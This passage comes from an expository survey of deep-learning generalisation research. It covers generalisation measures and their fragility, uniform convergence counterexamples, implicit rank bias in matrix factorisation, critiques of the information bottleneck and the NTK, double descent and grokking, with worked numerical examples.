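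Dziugaite and colleagues also showed that a measure can help predict error without causing it. Doubling all the weights of a linear classifier does not change its predictions, so the norm of the weights cannot cause its errors. But a support vector machine finds the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Under that rule, a small norm indicates a wide gap between the classes and a low error. Doubling the weights after training breaks this connection.

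### The 2020 competition

A measure that works well on the networks it was designed for may not work well on others. In 2020, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a competition on predicting generalisation, with separate development and final tasks. *Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (2020) describes an entry that judged trained networks by the quality of their internal representations. It reports high scores on both sets of tasks and good predictions across different architectures and training settings.

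The entrant reported these results itself. Success on the final tasks would be better evidence than a good fit to familiar networks, but it would not explain why training gives some networks better representations than others.

### Why no bound is tight everywhere

Even a bound that avoided the failures found in these comparisons would face a limit proved in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023). The paper calls a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every source of data. In the overparameterised setting, where a network has far more weights than training examples and could fit them in many ways, no bound that depends only on the training set and the learned function is uniformly tight.

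A simplified version of their proof shows why. It uses 1,000 images with two possible labels, a network that can produce any labelling of them, and a true labelling chosen at random. The training set is 500 of the images. One learner ignores the training data and always returns the same function, which happens to be the true labelling, so its error over the 1,000 images is 0%. A second learner chooses at random among all the functions that fit the training set. It gets about half of the other 500 images wrong, an error of about 25% over all 1,000. In both cases, the inputs to the bound are a random-looking function and 500 examples that the function fits perfectly. Nothing in these inputs distinguishes the two cases, so any estimate is off by at least about 12.5 percentage points in one of them.

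A bound that also depends on the learning algorithm could take different values for these two learners. But Gastpar and colleagues proved that if an algorithm learns one part of a sufficiently rich class of functions well, no bound for that algorithm can be tight for every source of data. This is because training data from a problem that suits the algorithm can look like training data from one that does not.

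These theorems allow labels that are unrelated to what the images show, so a bound could still be tight for ordinary photographs and ordinary training. Gastpar and colleagues say that sharpness might estimate error well if the only algorithm were SGD from random starting weights. They recommend that anyone who proposes a bound state the data or algorithms for which it should be tight. They also acknowledge that other researchers may consider uniform tightness unimportant, and that which published bounds their theorems cover is debatable.

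### The fragility audit

In *Position*, Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis examined the size of a measure's changes as well as their direction. They call a measure fragile if small changes to training that barely affect a network's performance can greatly change the measure's value or reverse its trend. Their audit keeps the architecture and data fixed and changes one training setting at a time.

In one experiment they trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 images from Fashion-MNIST. With SGD, momentum and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started at about 100,000 and fell steadily as they added data. When they switched to Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, and kept the same learning rate, the path norm was around 0.1 and no longer moved in one direction as they added data. With Adam's learning rate lowered to 0.001, the path norm started between 100,000 and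 a million and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test error barely changed across the three versions.

The path norm also kept changing after the networks had fitted every training image. It rose under Adam and slowly fell under SGD, while test error stayed on a similar scale. Zhang and Louis suggest this happens because training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up the network's scores, which need not change any prediction. In another test, they randomised a growing share of the labels, and a tenfold change in Adam's learning rate determined whether the path norm rose or fell as that share grew.

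Two networks with the same test error may still make different mistakes, so these results do not prove that the measure changed while the function stayed the same. Zhang and Louis addressed this with networks that rescale each layer's output to a standard size, so that multiplying the weights by ten does not change the function. They used this symmetry to prove that an exponentially growing learning rate and a changing weight penalty can together make the weights keep growing while the function at every step matches that of ordinary training. When they applied this to a network trained on MNIST, the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude, but the test error hardly changed.

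The most extreme examples are not typical, however. Zhang and Louis also trained networks with three architectures on two data sets, using two optimisers, seven learning rates, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. For pairs of networks with the same architecture, the same data set and test errors within one percentage point, they calculated the median of |ln C₁ − ln C₂|, where C₁ and C₂ are the two networks' values of a measure. The table converts this median into the factor by which the values typically differ.

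| Measure | Typical factor between networks with similar test error |
|---|---|
| Number of weights | 1 |
| Magnitude-aware PAC-Bayes bound | 1.1 |
| Inverse margin | 1.2 |
| Original PAC-Bayes bound | 1.7 |
| Path norm | 2.9 |
| Distance from starting weights | 4.1 |
| Product of spectral norms | about 10^28 |

A typical difference in path norm is thus about threefold. These factors are also hard to compare between measures, because they depend on the formula as well as the network. Taking the square root of the path norm would lower its factor from 2.9 to 1.7 without changing how it ranks any two networks. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that stability alone is not enough. The number of weights is perfectly stable but a poor guide to generalisation.

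The original PAC-Bayes bound, which combines the norm of the weights with the amount of random noise they can tolerate, is less sensitive to training settings than the path norm. But its values were nearly identical for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the networks made far more errors on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

Zhang and Louis also examined a bound from 2022 that comes unusually close to the true error. The bound is the training error of a compressed version of the network plus a complexity term. As the training set grew, the complexity term stayed almost flat, while the compressed network's training error rose towards the test error. The bound was therefore close to the true error mainly because the compressed network made so many training mistakes, even though the original network could have fitted the same data almost perfectly.

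### The measure that passed

The marginal-likelihood bound, which depends on the probability that random weights fit the training data, did much better in the audit. As in the original experiments by Valle Pérez and colleagues, it ranked the three data sets correctly and rose with the share of random labels. It also fell with the test error as training sets grew. Another test used MNIST images with shuffled pixels. A fully connected network's architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours, so applying the same shuffle to every image should make no difference. The bound stayed at 14%, and the test error at about 3%. Shuffling the training and test images independently, which destroys the useful information, raised the bound to 53% and the error to about 50%.

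Louis's group developed this bound. Valle-Pérez and Louis tested it in 2020 on 19 architectures and five image data sets. They found that it tracked differences between architectures and data sets but could not capture the effects of width or the choice of optimiser. The audit therefore compared other people's measures with one that one of its own authors had helped to design, on several tests that suit that measure.

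The bound is automatically stable under changes to the optimiser, the learning rate or the length of training, because Zhang and Louis calculate it from a Gaussian process and never use the trained weights. For the same reason, it cannot reflect feature learning or explain why one way of training works better than another. Of the seven settings that Jiang and colleagues varied, only depth could change the bound, so its average τ in their one-setting test could not have exceeded 1/7, or 0.14. Magnitude-aware sharpness scored 0.52. Zhang and Louis accept most of these limits and describe the bound as a calibration tool, not an oracle.

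They also call for approximations that need less compute and work on modern networks. Lyle (2022), in *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, derived estimates of the marginal likelihood from the losses recorded during training. The probability of a training set equals the probability of the first example, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. A model that predicts new examples well after seeing only a few therefore has a high marginal likelihood. This may help explain why Jiang and colleagues found that the speed of optimisation could predict generalisation.

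### What a failed measure refutes

A theorem that gives an upper bound on the generalisation gap can be true even if its bounds rank networks in the wrong order. Suppose two networks have gaps of 5% and 10%, and the theorem gives bounds of 900% and 400%. Both bounds are true. The spectral bound's poor record refutes the claim that networks with smaller spectral norms can be expected to have smaller gaps, but not the theorem itself. It also leaves little reason to think that these norms explain generalisation. Similarly, capacity bounds allow a larger network to have a smaller gap, but the number of weights is a bad predictor of which network will have the smaller gap.

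Measures can also fail because they poorly represent what a theory describes. The theorem that gradient descent finds the largest margin applies to linear classifiers, so the path norm of a ResNet trained with Adam does not test it. The path norm's erratic behaviour may even reflect implicit bias. Zhang and Louis had found that in linear regression, whether a norm keeps growing or levels off as data are added depends on which kind of solution the optimiser favours. The path norm's trend may differ between SGD and Adam because the two optimisers favour different solutions. Some researchers therefore regard sensitivity to the optimiser as a useful property. Zhang and Louis agree that a measure should change when the learned function changes, and object only to large changes when performance stays the same.

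The evidence on sharpness is the hardest to interpret. Magnitude-aware sharpness was the best of the main measures in 2019, with a positive average τ for all seven settings. But the 2020 comparison found that related flatness measures were completely wrong about some changes in depth, which contradicts the claim that flatter networks always generalise better. Both studies are consistent with the weaker claim that flatness usually goes with a small generalisation gap. Zhang and Louis also cite work on sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks weights whose neighbours all have low loss, and report that it typically improves accuracy. This evidence comes from an intervention, but the method may also change other things about training.

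None of the rankings shows that flatness itself reduces the generalisation gap. Sharpness had one of its highest scores, 0.76, in groups of networks that differed only in learning rate. A larger learning rate leads gradient descent to flatter regions, as the edge of stability shows, but it may improve generalisation in some other way. Comparing these networks cannot separate that effect from an effect of flatness, because the learning rate changes other aspects of the run as well as sharpness.

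## Predictions derived from a theory and then checked

A measure used to rank large sets of networks by how well they should generalise can fail for reasons that have little to do with the theory behind it. A more direct test is to work out what the theory predicts for a specific problem, then check the prediction by solving the problem on paper or training a network on it. Researchers have tested four accounts of generalisation this way: uniform convergence, the preference for small norms, the information bottleneck and the infinite-width kernel.

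### Uniform convergence

After the random-label experiments, theorists hoped for a useful bound that covers only the functions SGD finds, rather than every function a network can express. They usually described those functions by the size of the weights or their distance from the starting weights. If such a bound explains generalisation, it should shrink as the training set grows, at roughly the same rate as the test error.

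Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested on MNIST whether generalisation bounds fall as the training set grows, as the test error does. They trained a five-layer network using SGD with a batch size of 1 until it classified 99% of the training images with a margin of at least 10. The test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, where m is the number of training images, but two well-known bounds rose at least as fast as m^0.68. At these rates, 16 times as many images would reduce the error by more than two thirds and increase the bounds more than sixfold. The bounds rose because the weights moved further from their starting values and the layers' spectral norms grew. The bounds scaled better with m when the batches were larger, so uniform convergence might still have explained generalisation if the functions that SGD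 finds were described more accurately.

Nagarajan and Kolter then built a problem in which no description helps. Each input has a few signal coordinates, which point one way for label +1 and the opposite way for −1. It also has a huge number of noise coordinates, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero. A linear classifier starts with its weights at zero and takes one gradient step per training example, so its final weights are the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The signals add up, while the noise from different examples points in unrelated directions.

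Suppose there are 1,000 training examples and 1,024,000 noise coordinates. An example's score is the classifier's output multiplied by the correct label, so a positive score means a correct answer. The signal contributes 4 to every score. On a new example, the noise usually contributes between −2 and 2, so the score is almost always positive and the test error is about 3 in 100,000. On a training example, the weights contain that example's own noise, which adds about 32 and brings the score to about 36. Reversing the noise in every training example, while keeping the signals and labels, changes the scores to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets all of these modified examples wrong.

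Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed training set is exactly as probable as the original. Uniform convergence requires every function that the algorithm might return to have about the same error on all plausible training sets as on new data. It allows exceptions for a small share of unlucky training sets, but these must be the same for every function. Every training set has a reversed partner, so excluding even a quarter of all training sets leaves at least half of the pairs intact. In nearly all of these pairs, the classifier trained on one set has an error close to 0% on new data and 100% on the other set. The bound is therefore close to 100%, even though it covers only functions that the algorithm returns, all of which generalise well.

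Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained neural network. They sampled points from two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and trained a network with 100,000 hidden units to tell which sphere a point was on. Its test error fell as they added data. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified every moved point. They conjecture that SGD finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny distortions around the training points, where new inputs rarely fall.

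This is consistent with the classical theorem that a class of functions is learnable only if uniform convergence holds for it. Chatterjee and Zielinski point out that the theorem allows uniform convergence to fail for a particular algorithm on a particular distribution, which is the case that matters for deep learning. The counterexample applies to two-sided bounds, which limit how far the training error can be from the expected error in either direction. Nagarajan and Kolter show that existing PAC-Bayes bounds also fail in their examples, but they do not rule out a purely one-sided bound, or success when training includes an explicit penalty on the weights.

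Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied by applying uniform convergence to a different function. They compare the trained predictor with a surrogate, which resembles it but ignores some accidental details of the training data. The generalisation gap then splits into three parts:

gap = (test error of predictor − test error of surrogate) + (gap of surrogate) + (training error of surrogate − training error of predictor)

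Suppose the predictor has a training error of 0% and a test error of 5%, and the surrogate has 3% and 4%. The predictor's gap of 5 points is the sum of the 1-point difference in test error, the surrogate's own gap of 1 point, and the 3-point difference in training error. Uniform convergence has to explain only the surrogate's gap. In linear regression with more features than examples, the surrogate is the smallest-norm fit to the labels with their random noise removed. Negrea and colleagues proved that uniform convergence fails for the trained predictor but holds for the surrogate, under conditions on the data that make interpolation harmless. Their original theorem assumed slightly weaker conditions, but another researcher found an error in it. In a problem modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, uniform convergence worked after a few bits of information were discarded.

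This defence narrows the theory by making uniform convergence one step in an explanation, and other arguments have to account for the rest of the generalisation gap. The two simple models that Negrea and colleagues worked through don't show how much of a deep network's gap a surrogate could explain. In his thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan suggested that future work might either modify uniform convergence or replace it. He turned to using unlabelled data to estimate how well networks generalise.

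### Norms and rank in matrix factorisation

Gradient descent started from zero finds the smallest-norm solution in linear regression, so many theorists hoped that it minimises some other norm in neural networks. They usually test this on matrix factorisation because it is simple enough for proofs. The task is to fill in a partly observed table using a product of weight matrices.

A matrix's nuclear norm is the sum of its singular values, which are the factors by which it stretches inputs along certain perpendicular directions. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in *Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization* (2017) that gradient descent converges to the solution with the smallest nuclear norm if the steps are small enough and the starting weights are close enough to zero. They proved this for a restricted set of problems. In their experiments, the nuclear norm was low but did not always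 reach the minimum. The conjecture predicts that it will reach the minimum however few of the matrix's entries are used for training.

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, tested this on 100-by-100 tables of rank 5 and rank 10. When enough entries are visible, the table with the smallest nuclear norm is also the true low-rank table, so many earlier results could not distinguish a preference for small norms from a preference for low rank. Arora and colleagues therefore also hid more of the entries. Gradient descent then found solutions with a larger nuclear norm than necessary but a lower effective rank, a smooth version of rank in which tiny singular values hardly count. This tendency was stronger with three matrices than with two.

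Arora and colleagues also extended the 2017 proof and found that, in the restricted problems, gradient descent minimises the nuclear norm with any number of matrices. The theorem thus gave no hint of the effect of depth that they saw in their experiments. To explain this effect, they worked out how each singular value σ changes during training. With N matrices, its speed is

speed of σ = N × σ^(2 − 2/N) × (pull of the loss)

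Suppose two singular values are 0.1 and 0.01, and the same small increase in either would reduce the loss equally. With a single matrix, they grow at the same speed. With two matrices, the larger grows 10 times as fast as the smaller, and with three, about 22 times as fast. A few singular values therefore become large while the rest are still close to zero.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, tested whether training prefers a small nuclear norm or low rank, using a 2×2 matrix with one missing entry, x. The top row is (x, 1) and the bottom row is (1, 0). The nuclear norm is √(x² + 4), so a preference for a small nuclear norm would give x = 0, while a preference for low rank would push x away from 0.

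| x | Singular values | Nuclear norm | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 10.1 and 0.1 | 10.2 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 100.01 and 0.01 | 100.02 | 1.001 |

No value of x gives the table a rank of exactly one, but a large enough x brings it arbitrarily close. The proof that gradient descent moves toward large x uses the determinant, which is the product of the top-left and bottom-right entries minus the product of the other two. If the steps are infinitesimal and the starting weights are suitably balanced across the matrices, the determinant of the learned table cannot change sign. A table that fits exactly has a determinant of −1. With common random starting weights, the determinant starts positive half the time. In those runs, the table can approach an exact fit but never reach one.

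Suppose that, in such a run, the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01 and the other two observed entries are 1. The determinant, 0.01x − 1, is then positive only if the missing entry x is above 100. When the bottom-right entry reaches 0.001, x must be above 1,000. As the training loss approaches zero, x grows without limit, which makes every norm of the matrix do the same, while the effective rank falls towards one. In Razin and Cohen's experiments, which used ordinary small steps, the missing entry also grew as the loss fell, especially with three or more matrices.

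The 2017 conjecture covered only runs that converge, and this one does not. But Razin and Cohen also showed that if the observed 0 is replaced by a small enough number, the norm need not grow for ever and can still end up as far above its minimum as one likes. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) gives another example, a 4-by-4 table whose observed entries are all 1 or 100. It can be completed with rank two and a nuclear norm of 400, but gradient descent from infinitesimally small starting weights converges to a rank-one table with a nuclear norm of 20,002.

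These results refuted the conjecture as a general rule, and a theory based on rank, which the 2020 paper calls greedy low-rank learning, replaced it. In this theory, gradient descent from tiny starting weights first approaches the best solution of rank one and increases the rank only if that solution does not fit the data. This agrees with the speeds that Arora and colleagues derived. But low rank is not a universal rule either, because Arora and colleagues constructed problems in which gradient descent reaches the smallest nuclear norm even though a nearby solution scores better on measures that approximate rank more closely.

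Razin and Cohen found a similar tendency towards low rank in tables with more than two dimensions, which correspond to a type of nonlinear network. They suggest that rank may be the key to generalisation in deep learning. But the theory can't predict anything about an ordinary image classifier until someone defines rank for the function the classifier computes.

### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck theory describes each layer of a network by how much its output reveals about the input and about the correct label. It measures both as mutual information, the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked both measures during training and reported a fitting phase, in which both rose, followed by a compression phase, in which information about the input fell. *A Critical Review of Information Bottleneck Theory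 and its Applications to Deep Learning* (2021) recounts that the compression phase was much shorter when the network had less training data.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that deep networks generalise well because of compression, which removes details of the input that are irrelevant to the label. They attributed compression to the randomness of SGD, and Tishby (2018) again linked it to the random dynamics of training in a tutorial the following year. If they were right, networks that generalise well should compress whatever activation function they use, and compression should disappear when training uses no random batches.

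Saxe, Bansal and colleagues tested both predictions in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019, first presented in 2018). They reproduced the two phases with the original code, which used tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. They then switched to the more widely used ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. The same contrast appeared in larger networks trained on MNIST, where they used a different method to estimate information. When they trained tanh networks on the whole training set at every step, the networks compressed about as much as under SGD. They also found that networks can generalise without compressing and compress without generalising.

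The explanation lies in how researchers measured information. When inputs are continuous, the mutual information between the input and a layer is usually infinite, because the layer's exact output can identify the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had sorted each unit's outputs into 30 equal bins to get finite numbers. If a tanh unit has a small weight, its outputs are all near zero and fall into a few bins. As the weight grows, the outputs spread across more bins, and would carry log₂ 30 ≈ 4.9 bits if they filled all of them evenly. With a very large weight, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1 and falls into one of the two end bins, so the measured information is about 1 bit. The measurement therefore rises and then falls, although the network itself does no binning. A ReLU unit's positive outputs have no upper limit, so they don't pile up near a maximum.

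Saxe and colleagues found support for part of the original idea. They trained networks with some inputs that were irrelevant to the task, and information about those inputs fell. But this happened while information about the relevant inputs was rising, rather than in a separate phase afterwards.

Later papers disputed the measurement. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reported compression when the estimator adapts to the network's activity. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) avoided estimation by studying networks that compute with low-precision numbers. Each unit in these networks has a limited number of possible outputs, so the mutual information is finite and researchers can calculate it exactly. With tanh, only the last hidden layer showed compression, and with ReLU no hidden layer did. The output layer showed compression, but larger networks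 lost no information in their hidden layers. The exact calculation is better evidence than an estimate because the rounding is part of the network rather than the experimenter's choice.

*Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory* (2023) found that hidden ReLU layers sometimes compress and sometimes do not, and added an auxiliary function to the theory to cover both cases. The revised theory is consistent with either result, so it no longer predicts which will occur. The critical review raises another problem: mutual information stays the same under any reversible transformation. A layer's output could be reversibly scrambled until the next layer couldn't use it, and neither of the two quantities in the theory would change.

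The claims about deep networks in general failed these tests. The 2020 review *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* attributes the compression phase to units that saturate at both ends, as tanh does, and not to the dynamics of learning. Narrower questions remain about which layers lose which information, and the answers depend on the type of unit and on how researchers measure the lost information.

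### The infinite-width kernel

The kernel theory differs from the other three in that nobody disputes its main theorem, that the neural tangent kernel stays constant in the infinite-width limit. The open question is whether real networks are wide enough for the limit to describe them. If they are, a network and its kernel should have similar test errors, and both errors should fall at the same rate as the training set grows.

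*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared networks with their kernels on CIFAR-10, starting with conditions close to the theory, a squared loss and a small constant learning rate. The kernels outperformed fully connected networks and convolutional networks that flatten their final features into one long list, but did worse than convolutional networks that average those features over all positions in the image.

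Much of the difference for fully connected networks is due to chance, because one network's predictions depend partly on its random starting weights, whereas the kernel method uses the average prediction. When Lee and colleagues averaged the predictions of several fully connected networks, the difference disappeared. The theory still failed for convolutional networks that average over positions, because groups of these networks clearly outperformed the best kernels. It did better on early stopping, which had nearly the same effect as a standard form of regularisation applied to the kernel.

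Two common training practices, large learning rates and weight penalties, can also make even wide networks behave differently from the kernel, and both usually improved accuracy. In the convolutional networks that used one long list of features, a weight penalty combined with early stopping raised accuracy by 10 to 15 percentage points, which put them ahead of their kernels. A simpler kernel, which corresponds to training only the last layer, also usually did better than the neural tangent kernel. This makes it hard to attribute the success of infinitely wide networks to the training of their earlier layers.

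The ranking of two models by error can change with the size of the training set. In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) therefore compared how fast the error falls as the training set grows. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in realistic synthetic images. The test error was roughly proportional to n^−β, where n is the number of training images, so a larger β means the error falls faster.

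| Model | β | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | about 10 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | about 26 times as much |
| Kernel of the untrained finite network | 0.185 | about 42 times as much |

The network kept its advantage when Vyas and colleagues changed its width from 64 channels to 16 or 1,024, lowered the learning rate tenfold, or replaced SGD with gradient descent on the whole training set. In all these cases β was at least 0.26.

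They also kept the training set at 4,000 images and made the network steadily wider. Its test error first fell, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The rise was clearer on a second task, judging whether house-number digits were odd or even, where they could use up to 4,096 channels with 1,000 images. The theorem correctly predicts the limit that very wide networks approach, but these networks generalised best at smaller widths. According to the theorem, a network matches the kernel only when its width is much greater than the number of training examples, whereas in practice the training set is usually far larger than the width.

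Vyas and colleagues traced the difference to feature learning. For about the first 140 batches, half a pass through the data, the network behaved much like its initial kernel, and then the two diverged. A kernel taken from a trained network and fitted to the same images did about as well as the network, so changes in the kernel account for the network's advantage. But a kernel taken after training on 16,000 or 64,000 images improved slowly with more data, with a β of about 0.10, so the network evidently keeps learning better features as the training set grows. Proposed corrections that let the kernel change but hold its higher-order counterparts constant did not match the network either.

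Vyas and colleagues obtained these results on two image tasks with two labels each, and do not claim the results hold for all data or architectures. Their networks also used the weight scaling for which the kernel theorem holds. With smaller starting weights, even infinitely wide networks can learn features, so the experiments count against the kernel limit but not against every theory that assumes infinite width.

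The kernel theory's theorem still holds, but the theory applies much less widely than it once seemed to. It describes very wide networks, the start of training, and the average behaviour of fully connected networks trained in small steps. Simon and colleagues defend the use of limits in general, arguing that every branch of mechanics uses them to simplify. Others use the kernel as a measuring tool. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) accepts that feature learning disappears in the limit and instead tracks how the kernels of finite networks change. Larger models and larger data sets reduced the error at similar rates, but enlarging the model changed the kernel's overall strength at the start of training, while adding data changed how that strength developed afterwards.

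## Unexpected training and test curves: double descent and grokking

Those four theories made predictions that researchers could then check. With double descent and grokking, researchers saw the curves first and have since proposed many explanations for each. Experiments that shift or remove a curve therefore test these explanations better than checking whether they fit the original curve does.

### The double-descent curve

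Textbooks describe test error as a U-shaped function of a model's size. A small model misses real patterns, and a large one also fits chance patterns in the training sample, so the best size lies in between. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, argued that the U is only the first part of a longer curve. Test error peaks near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can just fit every training example, and falls again as the model grows further. They reported this for models including two-layer neural networks, decision trees and linear regression on random features.

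Nakkiran and colleagues extended the finding to deep networks in *Deep Double Descent* (2020). They found that test error can fall a second time as the network grows or as training continues, and that more data can raise it. More data can do this by moving the peak in test error, which in linear regression lies where the number of parameters equals the number of training examples. A model with 1,000 parameters is well past the peak with 500 examples but right on it with 1,000, so doubling the data can raise the test error.

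The peak in test error comes largely from noise in the labels. Along each direction in the data, a linear model needs a weight w such that sw equals the label, where s measures how much the training inputs vary in that direction. When there are about as many weights as examples, s is usually close to zero in some direction. If s = 0.01, an error of 0.1 in the label shifts the weight by 0.1/0.01 = 10, which ruins predictions on new inputs. Adding many more features raises the smallest values of s, so the test error falls again.

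A penalty λw² on the weight also removes the problem by changing the shift to 0.1s/(s² + λ). With λ = 0.01 the shift is about 0.1, a hundredth of what it was. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite work from 2021 and 2022 to argue against expecting double descent in a suitably regularised model, whether the regularisation comes from an explicit penalty, early stopping or SGD. They suggest this is why studies of how language models and vision transformers improve with size generally do not find it. A theory that predicts a peak at the interpolation threshold regardless of how the model is trained would therefore be wrong.

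### Is parameter count the right axis?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, reproduced the 2018 experiments that did not use neural networks, mainly with 10,000 MNIST images. They found that in each experiment the second descent began exactly where the way of adding parameters changed.

| Model | Parameters added before the switch | Parameters added after it |
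|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | More leaves in a single tree | More fully grown trees, whose predictions are averaged |
| Boosting | More rounds, each adding a ten-leaf tree that corrects earlier errors | More independently boosted models, also averaged |
| Linear regression | More features, up to the number of examples | Features beyond the number of examples |

A single tree cannot have more leaves than there are training examples, so Belkin and colleagues had to switch to averaging several trees to grow the model further. When Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately, neither error curve had a second descent. The curve was U-shaped or L-shaped as trees gained leaves, and L-shaped as the number of trees rose. They could move or remove the double descent peak by switching earlier from adding leaves to adding trees.

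In linear regression the switch is harder to see, because the experimenter just keeps adding features. Each feature is a wave with a random direction and frequency, and the model learns how much weight to give it. Once there are more features than examples, infinitely many sets of weights fit the data, and the experimenter uses the set with the smallest norm. Curth and colleagues proved that this is the same as a two-stage procedure. With 10,000 images and 30,000 features, the first stage finds the 10,000 main directions in which the features vary, without using the labels. The second stage fits an ordinary regression on those directions. Adding more features improves the directions but leaves the regression the same size. Curth and colleagues produced curves with several peaks by alternating between the two ways of adding features. They also found second descents in models that never fit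 their training data exactly, so interpolation cannot be the cause.

They then looked for a better measure of complexity. All these models predict by taking a weighted sum of the training labels. If sᵢ is the weight on the i-th label and n is the number of training examples, then

effective parameters = n × average of (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

where the average is over the inputs of interest. Suppose a model with 1,000 training examples predicts the mean label of the ten nearest ones. Ten weights are 0.1 and the rest are 0, so the squares add up to 0.1 and the model has 100 effective parameters. If it copies the single nearest label, it has 1,000.

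An interpolating regression predicts each training example by giving that example's label a weight of 1 and all other labels a weight of 0, so its effective parameter count on training inputs stays at n, the number of training examples, however many features it has. Its predictions on new inputs combine many labels, and the effective parameter count for those inputs falls as features are added beyond the interpolation threshold. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the count for new inputs, all three double-descent curves became U-shaped.

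This restores the textbook curve, but nobody can determine the effective parameter count from a model's size alone. An engineer who wants to know whether a larger model will do better still has to build it or analyse how it would weight the labels. The three researchers also left deep networks as an open question, so the result does not show that the curves of Nakkiran and colleagues would return to the textbook shape in the same way.

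### Linear models that reproduce the curves

Wilson argues that double descent is neither new nor specific to neural networks, and dates published examples back to at least 1989. His own example is a linear regression in which every feature is the correct answer plus random noise, so that a single feature predicts the answer poorly but many together predict it well. As he adds features, test error follows a double-descent curve, much as it does for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 when the network's layers get wider.

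He also reproduces the random-label results with models other than neural networks. His order-150 polynomial, which penalises higher powers more heavily, fits data with a simple structure reasonably well but can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process can fit CIFAR-10 without error when some of the labels are randomised, and its accuracy on new images falls only gradually as more labels are changed. Neither layers nor SGD can be necessary for these effects, though deep networks may produce the same curves for a different reason.

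Wilson's explanation for both kinds of model is that flat solutions fill more of weight space as the model gains parameters, so training finds them more easily. He measures this with effective dimensionality, the sum of λ/(λ + α) over the eigenvalues λ of the loss's Hessian, where α is a constant. With α = 1, eigenvalues of 99, 1 and 0.01 give 0.99 + 0.5 + 0.01 = 1.5, so the model has about one and a half well-determined directions. In his plots, effective dimensionality rises until the interpolation threshold and then falls along with the test error.

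Curth and colleagues had already objected that a measure of this kind does not fall in linear regression once parameters outnumber the n examples. A short calculation supports them. Beyond that point at most n eigenvalues are above zero, and adding a feature can raise them but not lower them. With α fixed, the sum can fall only if something else changes, such as the scale of the features. If volume explained the second descent, randomly sampled networks that fit the data should also generalise better as they get wider. Peleg and Hein found that they did not, though with at most 32 training images.

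### Grokking on a table of sums

In 2021, Power and colleagues reported grokking in networks trained on small tables of arithmetic and similar operations. In modular addition, the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number. If that number is 113, then 100 + 20 gives 7. The network receives each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input indicates that 20 is next to 21. It trains on some of the table's entries and must predict the rest.

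Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task. The full table has 113 × 113 = 12,769 sums. In one typical run, the network got every training sum right by step 200, but its test loss began to fall only around step 3,500, and it generalised well by step 6,000. So a network that started from ordinary random weights fitted the training data perfectly for thousands of steps while failing on new sums. Many of the comparisons between SGD and random sampling stopped training as soon as the network fitted its data, which on this task would have produced a network that generalises badly.

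Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what such a network eventually computes. For the sum a + b, it scores each possible answer c by adding up terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for a few whole numbers k. For 100 + 20 and c = 7, the bracket is 113 and every term equals 1, the maximum. For c = 8, the term with k = 1 is still 0.998, but the term with k = 50 is about −0.94, so using several values of k separates the right answer from its neighbours. This rule works for the whole table, including sums the network has never seen.

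### The circuit-efficiency theory

Varma and colleagues explain the delay as a contest between two circuits, meaning mechanisms inside the network that turn inputs into scores.

1. One circuit memorises the training sums, and another computes the general rule. Either can fit the training data.
2. The network learns the memorising circuit faster, so it soon has perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy.
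3. The loss keeps falling as the scores of correct answers grow, which pushes the weights up. Weight decay, a penalty on the squared norm of the weights, pushes them down.
4. The general circuit is more efficient, in that it reaches a given score with a smaller norm. If memorising takes a norm of 10 and the rule takes 5, the penalties are in the ratio 100 to 25.
5. Once the general circuit has begun to form, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the other. Test accuracy rises when its scores dominate.

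They tested this explanation in a simulation with two lookup tables of adjustable strength. With all the ingredients present, the test loss fell late. When they made the table that generalises less efficient, the test loss never fell, and when both tables could be learned equally fast, it fell without delay. The simulation shows that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking, but not that real networks contain them.

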